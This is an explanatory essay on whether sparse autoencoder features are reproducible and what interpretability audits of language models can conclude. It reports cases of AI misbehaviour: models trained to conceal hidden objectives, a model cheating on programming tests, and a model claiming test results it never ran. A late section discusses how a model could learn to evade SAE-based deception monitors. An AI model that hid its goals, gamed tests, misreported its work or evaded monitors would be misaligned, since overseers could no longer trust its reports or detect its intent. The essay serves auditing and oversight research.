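A dictionary can also score higher on consistency but be worse. On the image model CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar latents raised the score from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicate latents from 1 to 5,564. Duplicates make it easier to find a close match in another run without adding any new features.

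### Why a reproducible dictionary can still be wrong

A method can return the same wrong dictionary every time. Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for citations and (0.6, 0.8) for HTTP requests, and the two features are equally common and strong but never occur together. On every run, principal component analysis returns the direction halfway between these two and another at right angles to it, neither of which matches a feature the model uses.

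The most stable method Fel and colleagues tested on DINOv2 was convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that also builds its directions from averages of data points. It scored 0.933 for stability but explained only 55% of the variance. They also tested whether any single latent could be used to detect a given object in collages of four objects. Convex factorisation had the lowest accuracy on DINOv2, at 76%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 possible objects and 80% of the time with 20.

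If runs from different initialisations converge on the same features, those features are not accidents of the seed, but they can still be wrong because every run has the same training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when an SAE allows too few active latents, a dictionary of mixed features can have a lower loss than the correct one. Absorption is another error that lowers the training loss.

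Two reproducible methods can also disagree. On CLIP, an L1 SAE learned almost the same latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary as in one four times as large. With ConSDL, six latents in the larger dictionary corresponded to a single latent in the smaller one, and they covered details such as fur, tails and muzzles. We can't tell from stability which division the model uses, if it uses either.

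Consistency can still be a useful clue. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, with 100 true features and ten seeds, shows that the relationship can fail:

| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.538 | 0.502 |
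| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The TopK runs resembled one another more than they resembled the ground truth. Compared with the Matryoshka runs, they were more similar to one another but further from the ground truth.

Checking whether a reproducible latent is also correct requires a ground truth that does not come from the dictionary. Researchers could plant a known feature in a model, train SAEs from independent initialisations, and find the latents that recur. They could then check whether the recurring latent fires on all the planted cases, including those where a more specific latent might fire instead, and on no others, and whether ablating it removes the planted behaviour without affecting other behaviour. If a method repeats the same mistake across runs, it would produce a recurring latent that fails these checks.

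Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs of latents have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have similar directions. Comparing ablations between seeds in this way is useful, but it cannot replace checking against a known answer, because two latents could pass the comparison and still have the same gap.

Fel and colleagues came closer to testing correctness by comparing latents with directions that a model is known to use. An image classifier's final layer has one direction for each class, and they measured how closely the best latent matched each direction. With about 32,000 latents on one classifier, ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the best archetypal SAE. In the collage test on DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE scored 95% and TopK 81%.

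These results don't depend on agreement between runs, so Brzozowski and Chung's criticism does not overturn them. But the cluster centres may again explain them. Images of the same class tend to have similar activations, so a centre may already point towards its class before training. Repeating both tests on an ordinary TopK SAE with the same starting centres would show whether the archetypal constraint adds anything.

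## What can an auditor conclude from features that may not reappear?

A feature that another training run might miss can still be good evidence for some claims. If suppressing a latent stops a model from promoting a product, that result holds even if no other dictionary contains the latent. But if an auditor searches one dictionary for deception features and finds none, a dictionary trained with a different seed might have contained one.

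### What SAEs have added to audits

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known test of auditing methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench*. The methods under study included SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

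People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead. Most of its results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which wrote many openings for the model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

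SAE features did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation but revealed this only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that worked by prompting the model.

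Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more reproducible dictionary would not have helped, because the agent already had the relevant latents but didn't use them.

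Developers also use internal evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses features for "transgressive action". *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card's methods, describes one SAE, trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through a single snapshot of the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". An auditor can use one dictionary to test whether such a latent affects behaviour, but not to estimate how many similar latents a second training run would have added.

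By September 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 was using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written explanation. An AI investigator read transcripts that monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the explanations differed from what the model wrote. In one transcript, the model reported that its new strategy for a computer game won "decisively" in its test runs, though it had run no tests. The explanations at those words described it as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

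An NLA is a trained network, so a retrained one might explain the same activation differently, even though it has no numbered latents to match. All the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so the findings may not apply to the released version.

### Why plain probes make better monitors

The clearest negative results for SAEs concern monitoring. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested the classifiers on other datasets with different jailbreaks.

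A linear probe on the whole activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit its training data. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the weak latents. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the SAE is working as intended. Alternatively, Gemma may have such a concept, but the SAE fails to learn it.

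Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAE-based classifiers sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance. A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread was more favourable, finding that feature-based classifiers could compete with probes at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons, though it still described probes on raw activations as a strong baseline.

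One commenter on the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that the probing results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unknown features. Another objects that testing every concept at the same layer is unfair to SAEs, because a concept may be easy to isolate at a different layer.

Smith and colleagues discovered through their SAE classifiers that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences. They thought they could probably have found the differences without an SAE, given more time. An auditor who has labelled examples of a concept should therefore start with a probe. An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to label.

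### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che designed their atlas so that auditors could reuse discoveries from one model on the next. It works as follows:

1. Several reference models read the same text. One encoder combines their activations into a single code, z, and each model has its own decoder. The researchers label the latents once.
2. When a new model arrives, it reads the same text as the reference models. The encoder stays frozen, and the auditor fits only a linear decoder, D, that predicts the new model's activations, h, from the reference models' code.
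3. The auditor trains a second, smaller SAE on whatever the atlas failed to reconstruct:

$$r = h - Dz.$$

This gives the auditor two channels. The atlas channel shows how strongly the new model's activations depend on each labelled latent, and the residual channel contains new, unlabelled latents for the rest of the activations.

The researchers used five models and built two atlases of 65,536 latents, one without Mistral and one without Qwen. They then gave the excluded models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse or defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. For each objective, they ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts.

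A latent related to the planted objective came first in all six runs (three seeds for each of the two models). The Mistral experiments also included a separate SAE and a crosscoder. The activation ratio in the table compares activity on the two kinds of transcript.

| Method | Data used for each new model | Rank of first relevant latent | Median activation ratio, top six latents |
|---|---|---|---|
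| Separate SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual SAE | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 |

The ranking is less impressive than it looks because the transcripts already showed the objective. The auditor also needed matched controls and had to know which prompts would bring out the behaviour. Such an audit tests whether the method can find the mechanism behind a known behaviour, which is easier than discovering a behaviour nobody suspects.

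The training text may also explain much of the atlas's advantage. For the dessert objective on Mistral, the residual SAE trained on about 17,000 token positions, more than half of them from answers to prompts chosen to bring out the objective. The other methods trained on 400 million tokens, and such answers can have made up only a tiny share of those. A fairer control would train an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts without first subtracting the atlas's reconstruction.

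The residual is also a poor guide to what is new in a model. Even on the reference models, the atlas left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained, so a residual latent may represent something that every reference model shares but the atlas reconstructs badly. Conversely, if all the reference models have the same dangerous mechanism, it will count as normal in the atlas.

Wu and Che can keep using their labels only because they freeze the dictionary. This avoids the problem of features varying across seeds but does not solve it, so the atlas channel of every later audit will lack any feature that the frozen atlas missed.

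### Which claims does instability threaten?

The seed, the size of the dictionary, absorption and the model version threaten some claims much more than others:

| Claim | Seed | Size | Absorption | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This mechanism exists" | Little, once found | Affects the label | Can hide part of the effect | Holds only for the version tested |
| "This feature tracks deception on every input" | Some | Serious | Serious | Serious |
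| "No such feature exists" | Serious | Serious | Some | Serious |
| "The new version changed" | Serious if retrained | Serious if sizes differ | Some | This is what the claim is about |
| "Last year's label still applies" | Serious if retrained | Serious if sizes differ | Gaps may move | Serious |

### "This mechanism exists"

An intervention tests a direction in the model, and the result doesn't depend on where the direction came from. Wu and Che combined the six highest-ranked residual latents into one direction and suppressed it while the model wrote. The share of answers showing the planted objective fell from 100% to 59% at strength 14, 5% at 15 and 0% at 16. Control answers didn't show the objective at any strength. Suppressing the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64, so the mechanism seems to act during writing.

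The researchers warn that such interventions can make answers generic. A model that gives only generic answers will also stop recommending a dessert, so part of the fall could reflect general disruption. An auditor could find out how much by suppressing random directions of the same length or by checking whether the answers are still useful.

Adding a direction can be more misleading than removing one. In *AuditBench*, one tool steered models towards honesty, and the steered models often claimed misalignment they did not have. The auditing agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering shows what a direction can make a model do, but to show that the model uses the direction without steering, an auditor has to remove the direction and see the behaviour weaken.

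The auditor also needs fresh prompts for the final test. Suppose 1,000 latents have no effect on a behaviour, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. About 50 will pass the first test by chance, and two or three of those will pass again on new prompts.

Dictionary size mostly affects how an auditor should describe the mechanism. A latent that looks like "deceptive sales talk" in one dictionary might be split into separate latents for deception and selling in another. Suppressing the original direction still removes the behaviour, but it may be wrong to call that direction the model's deception feature. Absorption can make the effect of an ablation look too small.

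### "This feature tracks deception on every input"

No experiment can establish this claim in full, but an auditor can limit how often the latent misses. The test needs examples of deception chosen without looking at the latent. If it fires on all n examples, the highest miss rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a monitor misses none of 300 examples, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. At that rate, it would miss about 100 of 10,000 deceptive answers from a deployed model.

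The limit applies only to deception like that in the sample. This restriction is serious because absorption can concentrate all the misses in one subtype. Suppose phishing emails make up 1% of deceptive texts and the general latent never fires on them. A random sample of 300 deceptive texts has a 5% chance of containing no phishing emails (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The general latent could then fire on every text in the sample but miss every phishing email outside it. Testing each known subtype separately would reveal these misses.

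Another useful check is to run a linear probe alongside the latent, especially if the auditor reads the passages where the two disagree. Adding more seeds helps less, because flagging a passage when either of two matched latents fires catches more cases only if the latents miss different ones, and absorption can cause the same misses in every run.

A defensible version of the claim would give the share of cases detected, the kinds of deception tested and the model version.

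### "No such feature exists"

Suppose a latent has reappearance probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of n runs contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Reappearance probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

Nine runs are expensive on a large model, and 59 may be unaffordable. Runs that share initial weights or data order are less independent, so the auditor could need more runs. The auditor should also search every latent from every run, not just a pooled dictionary of the most common ones.

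The formula is only useful if p is known, and researchers can estimate p only for latents that have already appeared somewhere, which are a biased sample. Suppose a model has equal numbers of two kinds of feature, with reappearance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A single dictionary will contain nine of the first kind for every one of the second, so the average reappearance probability will be 0.82 for its latents, compared with 0.5 for all the features. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average of 0.75 for GPT-2, but this too covers only latents that appeared in a dictionary. The average for everything a dictionary could have contained is probably lower.

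Some features may have zero probability of appearing in any run. An L1 SAE with λ = 0.1 shrinks each activation by 0.05, so a feature whose strength never exceeds 0.05 gets no active latent of its own, whatever the run. The model can still use that feature, because later layers can amplify a weak signal.

Empty runs can therefore provide only limited evidence that a mechanism is absent. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a model has a certain mechanism. If it does, the auditor thinks it equally likely that each SAE run has a 30% chance of finding it and that no run ever will. Nine empty runs lower the chance that the mechanism exists from 50% to 34%, and infinitely many would lower it only to 33%. If the auditor knew that each run had a 30% chance of finding the mechanism if it existed, nine empty runs would lower the chance that it exists to about 4%.

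An estimate of how often the whole method finds mechanisms known to be present would help auditors. Wu and Che provide initial evidence, with six successes in six runs. Even if the runs were fully independent, however, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 39% of similar mechanisms. Their planted objectives were also easy to bring out with the right prompts. *AuditBench* warns that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

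An auditor who has labelled examples of a concept can also compare a probe on the original activations with one on the SAE's reconstructions, as Smith and colleagues did. If the first probe works much better, the dictionary has lost information about the concept, so the lack of a latent for it is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Auditors can't run this test for a mechanism nobody has thought of, because they would have no labelled examples of it.

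Researchers disagree about how much an incomplete dictionary matters, partly because they disagree about the purpose of an audit. In masking tests, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or next-token prediction, so an auditor who wants to describe a model's usual behaviour can mostly ignore them. Smith and colleagues argue that goals such as debugging a strange failure may need only a decent approximation of the model's computation. They doubt that current SAEs find a set of "true concepts", or that such a set necessarily exists.

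A test based on average loss can miss rare mechanisms. Suppose removing a mechanism changes the prediction loss by 5 on one token in ten million and has no effect on the others. The average loss changes by only 0.0000005, far too little for the test to detect. If the model writes ten billion tokens a day, the mechanism still acts 1,000 times a day. An SAE's training set of 500 million tokens would contain only about 50 examples of it, so the SAE would also be unlikely to learn a latent for it.

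Both arguments are right, but about different claims. An auditor can use an incomplete dictionary to explain a failure or find a useful direction, but a claim of absence fails if the dictionary is missing the relevant feature. The auditor can still defend a narrower claim, such as "We searched nine dictionaries and found no such latent." Wu and Che recommend that auditors report the reference models, the text, the part of the network examined and any unresolved doubts with every finding. When reporting an absence, auditors should also give the number of independent dictionaries, their sizes and the share of planted mechanisms that the same search found.

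### "The new version changed"

Comparing thousands of latents will produce some apparent changes by chance, even if an auditor trains dictionaries with several seeds for each version. Suppose the auditor trains four dictionaries per version and looks for features that appear in all four old ones and none of the new ones. An unchanged feature that appears in half of all runs has a 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, chance of showing this pattern. Among 5,000 such features, about 20 would show it by luck. The auditor should therefore treat features with this pattern as candidates for real changes and check them with new dictionaries or an intervention.

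An auditor can avoid matching features across separate runs by using a frozen dictionary or a crosscoder, but should use latent scaling to check any crosscoder latent that looks new.

How much the atlas explains also depends on its reference models. Wu and Che found that it left 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen was one of the reference models and 73% when it was not. In the second case, the residual contained a cluster of latents for law-and-order arguments on political topics. Suppressing these latents reduced law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% of answers on social issues, and refusals from 100% to 64% of politically sensitive questions. It had essentially no effect on answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

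The intervention is good evidence that the direction affects Qwen's answers, but weaker evidence that the framing is peculiar to Qwen. The researchers say that reference models with more similar training might have absorbed the same latents into the atlas. They also found no political prompts on which Qwen answered neutrally, so they limit the finding to the prompts they tested. A claim about two versions of one model has the same weakness if the auditor shows only that a latent matters in the new version. The auditor also needs to run the same intervention on the old version for comparison.

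### "Last year's label still applies"

Auditors already reuse labels from one model version on another. *AuditBench* applied SAEs that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B to fine-tuned versions of that model. The labels about AI governance were still useful after fine-tuning. But the SAEs were trained before the hidden behaviours existed and may have no latents for some of those behaviours, which could be one reason the SAE tool helped so little.

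The atlas makes a stronger assumption. Its code comes entirely from the reference models, so a latent for phishing fires on an email when those models represent phishing, even if the new model treats that email as harmless. The fitted decoder shows only how well the latent predicts the new model's activations on average.

Interventions give some evidence that atlas labels can carry over to new models. Wu and Che found latents connected with refusal in the reference models' code and added the corresponding directions to the excluded models. The refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The experiment didn't test whether each latent fires on the right inputs in the new model.

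An auditor who scores a label again on the new model's activations should test it on the old examples, new examples of the concept and near misses. A Korean-text latent that now also fires on Japanese would pass a test that used only Korean passages and random English ones. If an important claim depends on the label, the auditor should also repeat the intervention on the new model.

### When a model has learned to evade inspection

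Retraining with new seeds protects against errors that vary by chance. If each dictionary independently has a 20% chance of missing a mechanism, three will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. This calculation fails if something about the model makes every dictionary miss it.

Suppose a developer uses an SAE latent to detect deception and rewards the model for not activating it. The model may become less deceptive, or it may keep deceiving but represent the deception too weakly for an SAE to reconstruct. The mechanism could also become spread across many latents with innocent labels. In the last two cases, dictionaries trained with different seeds might agree closely with one another and all fail to reveal the deception.

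*AuditBench* gives indirect evidence that concealment makes audits harder. Its researchers trained models not to confess their hidden behaviours, and one of their two methods explicitly penalised confessions. On the models trained with that method, giving the auditing agent a tool that used the model's internals lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the behaviour was planted. But this training targeted what the models wrote, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn to hide a mechanism from an SAE.

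A mechanism can also stay inactive during the audit. The Mythos 5.1 card describes a simulated conversation in which the model supported an emotionally dependent user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the NLA explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well, and Anthropic did not consider this pattern a sign of significant misalignment. But if another model behaved well only when it represented a situation as a test, its harmful mechanism might never fire on the audit text, in which case training more dictionaries would not show it firing.

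One way to check is to suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes such experiments. These experiments depend on finding the right representation, so their failures may not be random either.

Auditors can test for evasion by having one group train a model to keep a known behaviour while avoiding detection by one set of SAEs. A second group, which isn't told what the behaviour is, then searches for it using new SAEs, linear probes, behavioural tests and the training data. If the new SAEs fail but another method succeeds, the behaviour is hidden from SAEs in general, not just from the set used in training. Developers should keep some of their auditing tools out of training so that the model is never rewarded for passing them.

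It remains unclear whether any current method would pass such a test against a capable model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that standard behavioural safety measures do not reliably handle failures such as deceptive alignment, and that it is not clear that current methods for studying a model's internals are sufficient for them either.
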